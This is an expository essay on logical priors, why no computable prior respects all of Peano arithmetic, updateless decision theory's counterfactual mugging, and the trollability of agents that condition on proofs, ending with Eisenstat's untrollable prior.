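# Logical priors and the commitments of logically updateless agents

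## Uncertainty about mathematics and choosing by policy

A logical prior is the set of probabilities that a reasoner gives to mathematical sentences before working out which are true. Philosophers of probability and computer scientists study logical priors because no real reasoner knows every consequence of what it already believes. Decision theorists also study them because an agent with limited computing power has to act before it has finished calculating. Some theorists think such an agent should choose a plan using its early beliefs and keep to that plan whatever it works out later. An agent that does this for mathematical discoveries as well as for observations is logically updateless. Its commitments therefore depend heavily on its first guesses about mathematics, and some of those commitments look odd, or plainly bad, once it has done the calculations.

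### A coin nobody saw and a digit nobody computed

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer running a program that an onlooker knows in full. The onlooker can still be unsure of the output, either because the input depends on a coin toss they did not see, or because the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd and they have not done the calculation. Uncertainty about the coin is empirical, since thinking alone cannot reveal how it landed. The digit's parity is a logical fact, which computation or proof alone can settle, and logical uncertainty is uncertainty about logical facts that the agent has not yet worked out.

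People readily assign probabilities to mathematical facts they don't know. In *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, Yuan (2016) asks for the 10^100th digit of pi and expects most readers to give each of the ten possible values a probability of about one tenth, although the digit is not random. Yuan's other example is a large number N that nobody has yet tested for divisors. A sensible first guess at the probability that N is prime is 1 divided by the natural logarithm of N, or about 1 in 230 for a number near 10^100.

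These look like ordinary probabilities, but the ordinary theory, Bayesian epistemology, does not allow them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes it, a reasoner spreads a total weight of 1 over mutually exclusive possibilities, and the probability of a claim is the combined weight of the possibilities in which it is true. The weights held before some piece of evidence comes in are the prior. The reasoner conditions on the evidence by setting the weight of every possibility it rules out to zero and scaling up the rest by a common factor until they sum to 1 again. For example, two tosses of a fair coin have four possible outcomes, each with a weight of one quarter. On learning that at least one toss came up heads, the reasoner lowers the weight of "tails, tails" to zero and raises the other three to one third, so the probability of two heads goes from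 one quarter to one third.

Now suppose that A implies B, meaning that B holds in every possibility in which A holds. Then the weight of B includes all the weight of A:

Pr(B) = Pr(A) + Pr(B and not A) ≥ Pr(A).

If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose, as Garrabrant and colleagues do, that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Then the digit is a 7 in every possibility where 1 + 1 = 2, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7, and anyone certain of the sum must be certain of the digit. If the digit is not a 7, then by the same reasoning the probability that it is a 7 must be 0. A probability of one tenth therefore breaks the rule in either case, even if nobody has noticed the implication. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience, and Garrabrant and colleagues trace its recognition back at least to I. J. Good in 1950.

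Hacking's 1967 paper *Slightly more realistic personal probability* opens with a passage by the statistician Leonard Savage. Savage points out that someone who has to bet on a remote digit of pi can comply with the theory of personal probability only by computing the digit, which would be "wasteful if the cost of computation were more than the prize involved".

Conditioning also fails when a reasoner discovers something by thought alone. In 1915 Einstein worked out that general relativity entails the odd drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had known about for at least fifty years, and he became more confident in the theory without making any new observation. A perfect Bayesian would have given that entailment probability 1 all along, so conditioning on it would have changed nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia uses the case as an objection to conditioning. It is also a fair picture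 of how scientists and mathematicians usually change their minds.

### What a theory settles and what it leaves open

Explaining how far this demand reaches requires a few notions from logic. A formal theory is a set of axioms and rules of inference, both explicit enough that a program can check whether a purported proof is valid. Peano arithmetic is the standard formal theory of the whole numbers. Its axioms cover adding one, addition, multiplication and induction, the principle that if a property holds of 0, and holds of n + 1 whenever it holds of n, then it holds of every whole number. A theorem is a sentence that has a proof in the theory, and a sentence is refutable if its negation is a theorem.

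The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains Kurt Gödel's result that any consistent formal theory containing a modest amount of arithmetic can neither prove nor refute some sentences. A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation, and the sentences it can neither prove nor refute are called independent. For example, Peano arithmetic cannot prove the sentence asserting its own consistency and, assuming that everything it proves is true, cannot refute that sentence either.

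Peano arithmetic settles every digit of pi, including digits too distant for anyone to compute. The function that takes n to the nth digit of pi is computable, meaning that some program halts with the right answer on every input. For any computable function, Peano arithmetic proves the right value at each particular input, because a finished run of the program is a finite list of simple steps and each step has a proof. It therefore proves or refutes "The trillionth digit of pi is even", along with any claim about the output of a long computation that does in fact halt. The proof may be far too long for anyone to carry out, but it exists, whereas an independent sentence has no proof of any length.

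Probabilities over sentences are coherent when they obey the laws of probability and give every theorem of the chosen theory probability 1. A coherent prior can therefore be uncertain only about independent sentences, which the theory neither proves nor disproves. Yuan explains this through models, the structures in which all the axioms hold. The ordinary whole numbers are one model of Peano arithmetic, others have extra elements, and a coherent prior amounts to a probability distribution over all of them. A reasoner who comes to believe that Peano arithmetic is consistent learns something, because conditioning removes the models in which that is false. But all the models agree about the trillionth digit of pi, so a coherent prior cannot be uncertain about it.

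In *Bayesianism in Math*, Shalizi (2021) argues that if a conjecture follows from the axioms, it has probability 1 from the start, so a Bayesian has nothing to learn about it. If it is independent of them, its probability may be strictly between 0 and 1, but proving theorems will never change it, since every theorem already had probability 1. Such an agent has no need to do mathematics, which makes it a very poor model of a mathematician. This seems correct as an account of the standard theory. It is a separate question whether we should therefore give up on probabilities for conjectures, as Shalizi thinks, or look for a weaker theory. Machines, like people, cannot meet the standard theory's requirements, since no program can compute coherent probabilities for the whole language of arithmetic, as Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) discuss in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*.

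The usual defence of the standard is an argument about betting. Suppose the trillionth digit is odd, but a reasoner gives probability one half to its being even. That reasoner should be willing to pay just under $50 for a ticket worth $100 if the digit is even. The ticket is worthless in every logically possible world, so buying it means accepting a certain loss, which is irrational.

Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, answers with an idea of Hacking's. A loss in every logically possible world shows that a reasoner is irrational only if the reasoner is in a position to see that loss. The worlds that should count are those the reasoner has not yet ruled out by observation or thought, which Hacking called personally possible. For someone who has not computed the digit, these include worlds in which it is even. Pettigrew's example is a first-year logic student filling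 in a four-row truth table for a formula that happens to be a logical truth. The student is surely not irrational to be unsure of the formula at the first row and to grow more confident with each row that comes out true.

On this view a computation works much as an observation does. It removes worlds, and the reasoner rescales the weights of those that remain. The reasoner must therefore give some weight to worlds that were always impossible, and something has to determine how much. Garrabrant and colleagues press this point against older proposals that suspend the rule about implication until the reasoner has proved that the implication holds. Those proposals do not settle what the probabilities should be before the proof. A logical prior, the assignment an agent starts from before it reasons further, supplies these probabilities.

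### Choosing a rule before the coin lands

Beliefs of this sort would matter less if an agent could always replace them with better ones before acting. The case for sometimes keeping the original beliefs comes from a puzzle in Nesov's LessWrong post *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). A later version swaps the two sides of the coin and cuts the prize from $10,000 to $1,000. In it, Omega, an honest being who predicts people's choices perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks you for $100 and offers nothing in return. If it lands tails, Omega gives you $1,000, provided that you would have paid had it landed heads. Omega explains all this only after the toss, and the coin has landed heads. Do you pay?

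A policy specifies what an agent will do after each thing it might observe or compute. The policies here differ only in what the agent does after heads.

| Policy | Result if heads | Result if tails | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay after heads | −$100 | +$1,000 | +$450 |
| Refuse after heads | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, anyone who could sign a binding promise to pay on heads would do so, because its expected value is 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $1,000 = $450. After seeing heads, the same person assigns tails probability zero, so the choice is between losing $100 and losing nothing. An updateful agent, which chooses each act by its current beliefs, refuses to pay. An updateless agent pays, because it follows the policy that an earlier belief state ranked best, whatever it has learned since.

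Neither answer rests on a mistake about the facts. The updateless agent knows that the coin came up heads, but it does not base its choice on that knowledge alone. Its policy can still prescribe different acts after different observations, so "updateless" does not mean that it ignores what it sees.

The puzzle works even with an imperfect predictor. If Omega is right with probability q about payers and refusers alike, the policy of paying averages −$50 + $500q and the policy of refusing averages $500(1 − q), so paying is better whenever q is above 0.55. The game must happen only once, though, because if it were repeated, an updateful agent would also pay in order to win money in later rounds.

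According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, agents who follow either of the two standard decision theories refuse to pay after heads, though they would see the value of agreeing beforehand to pay. Causal decision theory ranks acts by what they bring about, and evidential decision theory ranks them by how good it would be to learn that one had done them. The article adds that a causal decision theorist wants to commit only if the chance comes before Omega studies the agent. After that, nothing the agent does can affect the prediction, so even a promise made before the toss looks like a waste of $100. The article also says that an agent that suspects it may be the simulation Omega is running to make the prediction can have reason to pay on either theory, without being updateless.

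An agent that ranks acts one at a time, even from the earlier point of view, can do worse than one that ranks whole policies. In an example from LessWrong's article, an agent sees how a coin landed and picks $10 or $20. The experimenter also simulates what the agent would have picked had the coin landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two picks differ. An agent that ranks single acts may take $10 because it expects its counterpart to take $10. An agent that ranks policies takes $20, because "$20 either way" is worth $20, "$10 either way" is worth $10, and policies that pick differently depending on the coin are worth nothing. Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, switched to ranking policies to fix this fault in the theory's first version.

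Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), which introduced the first version of updateless decision theory, connects uncertainty about mathematics with choosing by policy. It treats the agent as a program and considers what each possible output would imply about every other program the agent cares about. The agent is not logically omniscient, so it cannot be certain of these implications, which include logical facts such as what Omega's prediction procedure will return when run on the agent. Dai had no theory of this uncertainty, so he used a placeholder, a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that supplies the probabilities.

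The agent's choice depends heavily on what that subroutine supplies. With the same payoffs, an updateless agent refuses to pay if it earlier gave heads a probability above 10/11 (about 0.91), because the policy of paying then had a negative average payoff. A commenter on Nesov's post invented a rival being, No-mega, who rewards exactly those people who would have refused Omega. If No-mega gives them $1,000, and the agent starts with probability p of meeting No-mega and 1 − p of meeting Omega, paying Omega is the better policy only if p is below 9/29 (about 0.31). An agent that started with p at 0.4 will therefore refuse Omega even after meeting it.

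With an ordinary coin, the natural earlier point of view is the moment before the toss. If the coin is replaced by the parity of the trillionth digit of pi, the earlier point of view is a state of mathematical ignorance, which comes in degrees. *Two Types of Updatelessness* says the agent should ignore enough logic to hand over the money, but not so much that it fails to understand the problem and does something random. Somebody has to choose the prior and the point at which the agent stops consulting later results. That leaves the question of which of the agent's mathematical beliefs further reasoning can still correct, and which have already permanently fixed what it will do.

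## Why no computable prior can respect all of arithmetic

No computable logical prior respects everything Peano arithmetic can prove, although such a prior would be the natural choice. Anyone building a logically uncertain agent therefore has to give up part of either computability or agreement with arithmetic, and what they give up affects what the agent can later come to believe.

### Reading a theory off the probabilities

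The logician Haim Gaifman formalised coherence in 1964. Let Pr be a function that assigns every sentence of arithmetic a number from 0 to 1. It is coherent with respect to Peano arithmetic if it meets two conditions:

1. If Peano arithmetic proves A, then Pr(A) = 1.
2. If Peano arithmetic proves that A and B are not both true, then Pr(A or B) = Pr(A) + Pr(B).

The other familiar laws follow, including the rule about implication. For example, Pr(A) + Pr(not A) = 1, because A and its negation are never both true and "A or not A" is a theorem.

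Gaifman also showed that a coherent function is a weighted mixture of complete consistent theories extending Peano arithmetic (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016, *Inductive Coherence*). A theory is complete if, for every sentence, it contains either that sentence or its negation. Each theory in the mixture is the set of sentences true in some model, so the mixture is another form of the distribution over models. Pr(A) is the total weight of the theories that contain A.

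Independent sentences prevent a program from computing such a function, because a search for a proof or refutation of one never ends, and no general test reveals this in advance. Distant digits of pi are not an obstacle. Asked for the probability that the trillionth digit is even, the program could compute the digit and return 0 or 1, however long that took.

No program can decide which sentences are theorems, but this alone does not show that Pr is uncomputable. A coherent function may give probability 1 to sentences that are not theorems, such as the one asserting that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so a program for Pr would not necessarily pick out the theorems. Mercier and colleagues avoid this problem by extracting a whole theory from the probabilities.

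Suppose a program computes Pr, meaning that it returns the probability of any sentence to whatever accuracy we request. Put all the sentences of arithmetic in a list, A1, A2, A3 and so on. Request the probabilities of A1 and "not A1" to ever greater accuracy. They sum to 1, so at least one of them is above zero, and sooner or later an answer will be accurate enough to show it. Keep that sentence and call it B1. Next, the probabilities of "B1 and A2" and "B1 and not A2" sum to Pr(B1), which is above zero, so one of these must also turn out to be positive. Keep A2 or its negation accordingly, and go on down the list. (The procedure waits for a positive answer because no finite accuracy can show that a probability is exactly zero.)

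If A1 is "2 + 2 = 5", its probability is 0 and the procedure has to keep the negation. If A2 asserts that Peano arithmetic is consistent and the prior gives it 0.9, the procedure keeps whichever of A2 and its negation it first finds to have positive probability. The argument works either way.

The kept sentences form a complete theory, since the procedure keeps every sentence or its negation. The theory is consistent, because any finite batch of kept sentences has positive joint probability, whereas a batch that Peano arithmetic refutes has probability 0. For the same reason, it contains all the theorems of Peano arithmetic. A program can tell whether any given sentence belongs to the theory by running the procedure until it reaches that sentence. Gödel's theorem rules out any theory with all these properties, so no program computes Pr.

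### When the probabilities collapse into truth

Mercier and colleagues ask how far from computable a prior over arithmetic has to be. They start from two demands that the philosopher Hilary Putnam placed on any logic of inductive reasoning. Its language should be rich enough to state scientific hypotheses, and a learning machine should be able to use its probabilities.

Their standard is definability. A formula of arithmetic defines a set of numbers if it is true of exactly the members of that set. For example, "there is an m such that n = m + m" defines the even numbers. Since we can number the sentences of arithmetic, formulas can also define sets of sentences, or a function that assigns probabilities to them. Every computable function is definable, but many definable functions are not computable, so a prior that no formula can define is far from computable.

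Many theorists have wanted more than the two conditions above. Coherence alone does not tie the probability of "some number has property F" closely to the probabilities that 0 has it, that 1 has it, and so on. The Gaifman condition does:

Pr(some n has F) = the limit, as k grows, of Pr(0 has F, or 1 has F, or ... or k has F).

Equivalently, the probability that every number has F is the limit, as k grows, of the probability that 0 to k all have it. This condition follows if we consider only models whose elements are the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Mercier and colleagues prove that it rules out any uncertainty about arithmetic.

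The claim that Peano arithmetic is consistent amounts to "for every n, n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1". For each n this is a finite check, so, assuming the claim is true, Peano arithmetic proves every instance. Every finite combination of instances then has probability 1, so the limit is also 1, and the prior must be certain of a sentence that Peano arithmetic cannot prove. The same goes for every true claim of the form "for every n, n passes this finite check". A false claim of that form has a counterexample that Peano arithmetic can verify, so it gets probability 0.

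The same argument applies to claims with another layer, such as "for every n there is an m such that the pair passes this check". Each instance, with n filled in, already has a probability that matches its truth value, so the limit matches the truth value of the whole claim. Repeating this for each further "for every" or "there is" gives every sentence of arithmetic probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. A formula defining such a prior would define arithmetical truth, and Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can do that.

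Gaifman and Marc Snir knew of this difficulty when they set out their framework in 1982. They proposed to call a prior definable if a formula defines it on simple empirical sentences, such as "the fiftieth swan is white", because under the Gaifman condition these probabilities determine all the others. Mercier and colleagues reply that this defeats the purpose of having a rich language. For a logical prior the reply seems decisive, since a logical prior is meant to handle the sentences that Gaifman and Snir set aside.

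### Probabilities that exist only in the limit

Mercier and colleagues show that some priors are computable in the limit if we drop the Gaifman condition and require only the two conditions for coherence. This means that, for each sentence, a program can produce an endless series of estimates that converges to the sentence's probability.

The construction goes through the sentences in order and adds each one to a theory, or its negation if the theory so far refutes it. No program can always tell whether a refutation exists, but a program can assume there is none, keep searching, and revise its answers whenever it finds one. Each revision rules out one combination of answers for good. The first ten sentences have 2^10 = 1,024 combinations of answers, so the program revises its answers to them at most 1,023 times.

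A single theory built like this gives every sentence probability 0 or 1, and conditioning can never change those probabilities. Mercier and colleagues therefore average several theories that start from different empirical assumptions. If two theories have weights 1/4 and 3/4, a sentence that only the first contains gets probability 1/4, which evidence can change.

*Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics* (Hahn, 2013) describes a more natural prior, due to Abram Demski. A random process draws sentences one at a time, and each extra symbol halves a sentence's chance of selection. The process skips any sentence that the earlier choices contradict or already imply, and it continues forever. The probability of a sentence is the chance that this process makes it true.

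Demski's prior is coherent, but it can still assign probabilities that ignore a known frequency. In Hahn's example, there are 10^100 statements with no logical connection to one another, and the agent conditions on the fact that exactly 90% of them are true. We would expect each to get probability 0.9. But the random process that defines the prior treats each statement it reaches as a fair coin toss until 10^99 of them are false, which takes roughly 2 × 10^99 statements, and then makes all the rest true. It tends to reach statements with short descriptions early, so these keep a probability of about 0.5.

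Mercier and colleagues show that no program can improve on a bare limit by producing guaranteed lower bounds that rise towards each probability. Because Pr(A) and Pr(not A) sum to 1, a lower bound on Pr(not A) gives an upper bound on Pr(A). A program with rising lower bounds for every sentence would therefore have falling upper bounds as well. It could then approximate each probability to any accuracy, and so would compute a coherent prior, which is impossible.

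The estimates converge at no known rate, so they are of little use at any given time. The program might give 0.99 to "The trillionth digit of pi is even" for a million steps, drop to 0.01, and still converge to the right answer. At any finite stage, no one knows how close the current estimate is, or even whether it is too high or too low. For the first ten sentences, we know there will be at most 1,023 revisions, but we cannot tell whether the last one has happened. Without a known rate, Mercier and colleagues conclude, "a miss here is as good as a mile". Statisticians also rely on limits, but they often know how quickly their errors shrink. A random poll of 1,000 people, for instance, has a margin of error of about three percentage points.

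*Inductive Coherence* raises the same objection for computations that take too many resources to run. A program could output arbitrary probabilities for a sentence until it had carried out the relevant computation, then switch to 0 or 1, and still be coherent in the limit. Requiring the program to be certain, by stage n, of every theorem with a proof of length n or less does not help, since the estimate can still be arbitrary until n reaches the length of the proof. This gap is especially serious for a logically updateless agent, which chooses its policy from an early belief state that coherence in the limit does not constrain.

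### Certainty about one kind of claim and error about another

Even if we can't satisfy the full Gaifman condition, we might hope to keep its most attractive consequence. The longer an agent watches a program run, the more confident it should become that the program never halts. "This program never halts" has the form "for every n, the program is still running after n steps", and each instance is a finite check. It seems reasonable to want a method whose probability for every true claim of this form converges to 1.

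Will Sawin and Abram Demski studied this wish at a workshop in July 2013, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research organisation, published their report in December 2014. According to the abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2014), convergence of this kind, together with some plausible coherence properties, forces the limiting probabilities of some short true sentences one level up to be arbitrarily low. These sentences have the form "for every n there is an m". One example is "this program returns an answer on every input", which means that for every input there is a number of steps after which the program has finished.

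The conflict arises from three assumptions. The method is a program whose estimates converge for every sentence; the limits are coherent; and every true claim of the form "for every n, n passes this check" has limit 1. A sentence can refer to itself through the numbering of sentences, as Gödel's does, so we can write a sentence S that amounts to this:

S: for every stage N, there is a later stage at which the method's estimate for S is below one in a million.

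Suppose S is false. Then after some stage N the estimate for S is never below one in a million, so its limit is at least that high. This bound is a true claim about all stages after N, each of which a finite computation can check, so by assumption the estimate for the claim has limit 1. Since the claim implies that S is false, coherence makes the limiting probability of S equal to 0, which contradicts the lower bound of one in a million.

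So S is true, and the estimate for S falls below one in a million infinitely many times. Because the estimates converge, their limit is at most one in a million. The same argument works for any other threshold above zero.

The problem affects ordinary-looking claims as well as contrived sentences about the method itself, like S. If a program fails to answer on some input, then "it never halts on that input" is true and has limit 1, so "it answers on every input" has limit 0. Suppose that every program that does answer on all inputs had a limit above zero. Then "the estimates settle above zero" would be true of exactly those programs, and computability theory shows that no criterion of that form can identify them. So some program answers on every input even though the method's probability for this is exactly zero in the limit. Conditioning can never raise a probability from zero, so no later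 evidence would correct the mistake.

The alternative is to give up the convergence, as Demski's prior does. However many steps a program has run without halting, "it halts eventually" remains consistent with everything observed, and the random process keeps some minimum chance of choosing that sentence. An agent with this prior might always assign, say, a 3% chance of halting to a program that never halts. This seems the better failing, since an agent can usually tolerate a small permanent doubt, but certainty in a falsehood can badly mislead it. Neither failing affects the digits of pi or the outputs of computations that halt, since a coherent limit has to get those right.

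### A prior that can confirm every general law

*Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (Hutter, Ng and colleagues, 2012) proposed a prior that, because of this trade-off, cannot be computed even in the limit. The paper uses higher-order logic, which allows statements about all properties and functions as well as about all individuals. One aim was for an agent to become confident of a general law after seeing enough positive instances.

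Their illustration is the philosophical problem of the black ravens. Suppose an agent's prior treats the colour of each raven as a separate fair coin toss. However many black ravens the agent sees, it still gives probability 1/2 to the next one being black. It also gives probability 0 to "all ravens are black", and nothing it sees will change that.

Now suppose instead that the prior puts 1% on "all ravens are black" and the remaining 99% on the coin tosses. After ten black ravens, the probability of the general law is

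0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99/1,024) ≈ 0.91,

and after twenty it is above 0.9999. In general, the probability of a law after n favourable instances is Pr(law) / Pr(first n instances). Under the Gaifman condition, the denominator falls towards Pr(law) as n grows, so the ratio approaches 1, provided that Pr(law) was above zero at the start.

Hutter and colleagues prove that a prior can confirm all general laws in this way exactly when it satisfies the Gaifman condition and gives positive probability to every sentence that has a suitable model. In a suitable model, roughly speaking, the language has enough names that any exception to a general law involves an object it can name. To build such a prior, they list all the sentences that have a suitable model and choose one for each. The model for the ith sentence gets weight 1/(i(i + 1)), so the weights sum to 1. The probability of a sentence is the total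 weight of the chosen models in which it is true.

This works well for ravens, whose colours no axiom settles. In arithmetic, the axioms settle every instance that a finite computation can check. Once we add the axioms of arithmetic, with a name for every number, the Gaifman condition gives every true sentence probability 1. If a program's estimates converged to these probabilities, Sawin and Demski's result would apply, and some true sentence would have a low probability, which is a contradiction. Garrabrant and colleagues, in *Logical Induction*, therefore reject the proposal as having no computable approximation. Hutter and colleagues acknowledge that their construction involves undecidable questions and leave open the problem of approximating it. Sawin and Demski's result rules out one natural solution, a program whose estimates converge to the prior, at least for the full language of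 arithmetic.

### What a designer can concede

One option is to give up computability and treat a prior like that of Hutter and colleagues as an ideal. Such a prior may help in thinking about perfect reasoning, but no agent can compute it. It also leaves no uncertainty about arithmetic, so it cannot represent the ignorance from which a logically updateless agent is supposed to choose.

A designer can instead require the prior to respect only propositional logic (the rules for "and", "or" and "not"), where truth tables settle every question in finite time, and let the agent treat proofs as evidence. Mercier and colleagues consider a similar rule for agents that do not know all the theorems. An agent that has learned both A and that A implies B would have to be certain of B, but it could still be unsure of implications it had not discovered.

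The remaining option is to let the probabilities become coherent only in the limit. The limit does not constrain the estimates along the way, so the designer needs another standard for them. A designer can also combine the last two concessions. *An Untrollable Mathematician* describes a prior by Sam Eisenstat that requires only propositional consistency at the start, and whose probabilities converge to a coherent distribution as the agent updates.

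## Learning mathematics by conditioning on proofs

No computable prior can give every theorem probability 1 at the start, so a computable agent has to learn most theorems over time. The standard way is to start from a prior that respects only "and", "or" and "not", and to condition on each sentence once it is proved.

Abram Demski, who tested conditioning on proofs in *All Mathematicians are Trollable* (2016), preferred it to other ways of learning because he thought an agent should respond to a new proof in a way its earlier self would endorse. If an agent uses its prior to plan what to do after each possible proof, its plan will usually match what it would choose by conditioning on the proof when it arrives. Demski set aside cases like counterfactual mugging with a logical coin, where what the agent does after one result affects its payoff under the other.

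If a sentence can be proved or refuted, conditioning on proofs eventually takes its probability to 1 or 0. Until then, and forever if the sentence is independent, its probability depends on which other theorems the agent has seen and, without limit, on the order in which it saw them.

### Lowering a belief with true statements

The core of the argument is mainly Scott Garrabrant's. Let P be a computable prior that obeys propositional logic and gives no theorem probability 0, since otherwise the agent could not condition on some of the proofs it sees. Then for any sentence x with probability strictly between 0 and 1, there is a theorem y with P(y given x) of at most 1/2.

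Suppose instead that every theorem had a probability above 1/2 given x. If z is refutable, then "not z" is a theorem, so z would have a probability below 1/2. A program could then compute P(s given x) for any sentence s and answer "theorem" if the result is above 1/2 and "refutable" otherwise. It would be right about every theorem and every refutable sentence, and its answers about independent sentences would not matter.

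No program can do this. Suppose D is a program that always answers and sorts correctly, and consider this sentence:

G: D answers "refutable" when given G.

If D answers "refutable", G is true, and Peano arithmetic can prove G from the finished run of D, so D was wrong. If D answers "theorem", G is false, and Peano arithmetic can refute G from the finished run, so D was wrong in this case too.

(A program that only approximates P cannot always tell whether a value is exactly 1/2. The argument still works with a slightly higher threshold, such as 0.51. Using it twice and joining the two theorems with "and" gives a theorem whose probability given x is about 0.26 or less.)

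Someone who wants to lower the agent's confidence in x now shows it a proof of "x implies y". This is a theorem because y is one, and anything implies a theorem. It is false only where x is true and y is false, so conditioning removes those possibilities and leaves all the others. If P(x) = 0.5 and P(y given x) = 0.4, the weights change like this:

| Possibility | Weight before | Weight after learning "x implies y" |
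|---|---|---|
| x and y | 0.2 | 2/7 |
| x and not y | 0.3 | 0 |
| not x | 0.5 | 5/7 |

The probability of x falls from 0.5 to 0.2/0.7 = 2/7, or about 0.29. It is easier to follow repeated lessons in terms of odds, the probability of x divided by the probability of "not x". The lesson multiplies the odds by P(y given x):

P(x and y) / P(not x) = P(y given x) × P(x) / P(not x).

The new beliefs are also computable, so as long as x still has some probability, Garrabrant's argument gives another theorem that counts against it. Conditioning on each one at least halves the odds of x. Starting from even odds, three exact halvings give odds of 1 to 8, a probability of 1 in 9, and ten give odds below 1 to 1,000.

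Demski compares this with real mathematicians' doubts about the axiom of choice, a standard assumption of set theory. The axiom implies the Banach–Tarski paradox, which says that one can cut a solid ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Someone who finds this hard to believe may reasonably come to doubt the axiom.

A reader of Demski's post asked what happens if a proof of "not x implies y" always follows the proof of "x implies y". Together the two statements are equivalent to y, and learning y multiplies the odds of x by P(y given x) / P(y given not x). If both probabilities are 0.4, the second proof cancels the effect of the first and returns the agent to even odds. So the effect in the table comes from leaving out the second proof. But if y has probability 0.4 given x and 0.8 given "not x", the pair still halves the odds of x, and the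 assumptions about P don't limit how far a long series of such pairs could move them.

### Beliefs that never settle

To raise x, the same person applies Garrabrant's argument to "not x". The argument gives a theorem y with P(y given not x) of at most 1/2, and a proof of "not x implies y" at least doubles the odds of x. Demski calls the person who picks the proofs a "troll", and calls a prior that allows this "trollable". If x is independent, no proof can settle it, and a troll can move the agent's belief close to 0 and close to 1 as often as they like using only valid proofs.

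An agent can also become confident in a falsehood that a computation would refute, as long as no one has finished the computation. Suppose the trillionth digit of pi is odd, and an agent starts with probability 1/2 that it is even. Doubling the odds ten times raises that probability to about 99.9%. Finishing the computation will correct the error, but too late for an agent that has already acted or chosen its policy based on its earlier beliefs.

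An agent that searches for proofs itself will find them in some order, and Demski's main worry was that this order might mislead it even without a troll.

Demski had hoped to avoid the problem by having the agent condition on the fact that a sentence has a proof, rather than on the sentence itself. The agent's prior would obey a provability logic, which is a set of rules for reasoning about what is provable. The logic Demski chose includes the rule that whatever is provable is true. Since a program can check what follows from these rules, a computable prior can obey all of them.

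To see why this fails too, call a sentence open if its negation has no proof. The sorting argument now gives a theorem y such that, given that x is open, the agent thinks y is open with probability at most 1/2. The troll shows the agent that "x implies y" is provable, which affects the possibilities as follows:

- If "not x" has a proof, then "x implies y" has one as well, so these possibilities lose no weight.
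- If x is open, y must be open too, because a proof of "not y" and a proof of "x implies y" would together give a proof of "not x". At least half the weight of these possibilities therefore goes.

The odds that x is open at least halve. Under the rules of the logic, every true sentence is open, so the probability of x is at most the probability that x is open, and it falls as well. Demski then arranges the proofs so that some beliefs never converge. In round n, the troll takes the first n sentences whose probabilities it can move both up and down, halves the odds of each at least n times, and then doubles them at least n times.

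### Why predicting the troll does not help

An agent learns little from the proof of a theorem it already expected, but Demski showed in May 2016 that learning the troll's habits does not make an agent immune, even if the troll is entirely predictable.

Let the troll take all the theorems in a fixed order, y1, y2, y3 and so on, and show the agent "x implies y1", then "x implies y2", and so on. The odds of x are multiplied by

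P(y1 given x) × P(y2 given x and y1) × P(y3 given x, y1 and y2) × ...

For the agent to resist, these factors would have to approach 1 fast enough to keep their product above zero. If they did, the product of the factors from some point on would be above 0.9. Given x and the theorems before that point, every theorem would have a probability above 0.9 and every refutable sentence a probability below 0.1. A program with those finitely many theorems built in could then separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which is impossible. So the product is zero, and the agent's belief in x falls towards zero.

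This troll can follow a simple program and have far less computing power than its victim, because it doesn't search for theorems the agent finds surprising. Being faster helps an agent that proves theorems in its own order, since it has nothing left to learn from a theorem by the time the troll presents it. But that order has to be a good one. If the agent instead uses its speed to work on whatever the troll is likely to present next, the troll still controls the order.

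Someone at MIRI suggested to Demski that the real mistake is to update on a fact while ignoring how it was selected. If a friend pulls balls out of a pit at random and they are all red, you can conclude that most of the balls in the pit are red, but not if the friend was looking for red ones.

### Eisenstat's prior

Sam Eisenstat's prior, which Demski presented in *An Untrollable Mathematician* in January 2018, includes an assumption about where the proofs come from. Like Demski's older prior, it draws sentences one at a time from a fixed distribution, mu, that gives every sentence a positive probability. Unlike the older prior, it rejects a sentence only if the rules of "and", "or" and "not" are enough to show that it contradicts the sentences already accepted.

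Eisenstat's new idea is to treat the sequence of accepted sentences as the sequence of proofs. When the agent sees its nth proof, of a sentence s, it conditions on the claim that s is the nth item in the sequence. This claim is stronger than "s is true", and conditioning on it makes the agent's beliefs easy to describe. After n proofs, the agent's probability for x is the chance that the random process, starting with those n sentences already accepted, goes on to make x true. A program can compute this probability to any accuracy, because the process checks only for propositional contradictions, which truth tables can detect.

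A bound on every belief follows quickly. Suppose the sentences proved so far settle neither x nor "not x". The chance that the next item is x equals mu(x) divided by the total mu of all the sentences that remain acceptable. That total is at most 1, so the chance is at least mu(x). The same goes for "not x", and the two probabilities sum to 1. So, until the proofs settle x,

mu(x) ≤ P(x) ≤ 1 − mu(not x).

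If mu gives 0.01 to x and 0.01 to "not x", the agent's belief in x stays between 0.01 and 0.99 whatever anyone shows it. Starting from even odds, a troll could halve the odds of x six times, lowering its probability to 1 in 65, but not a seventh time, because that would bring the probability below 0.01.

Suppose the troll has shown the agent proofs of "x implies y1" through "x implies y10", and mu gives 0.001 to the negation of each y. If the process draws "not y3" before x, for example, then x is false. Ignoring all other sentences, x has weight 0.01, "not x" has 0.01, and the ten negations together have 0.01, so the probability of x is one third. If the agent had instead conditioned on the truth of the ten implications, giving each y a probability of one half given x, the odds of x would have fallen to 1 to 1,024. In Eisenstat's version, each proof adds another way for x to fail, but all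 of these ways have to share the weight that mu has available. Even if the negations of the ys took up the remaining 0.98, the probability of x would be 0.01/(0.01 + 0.01 + 0.98) = 0.01, which is the lower bound.

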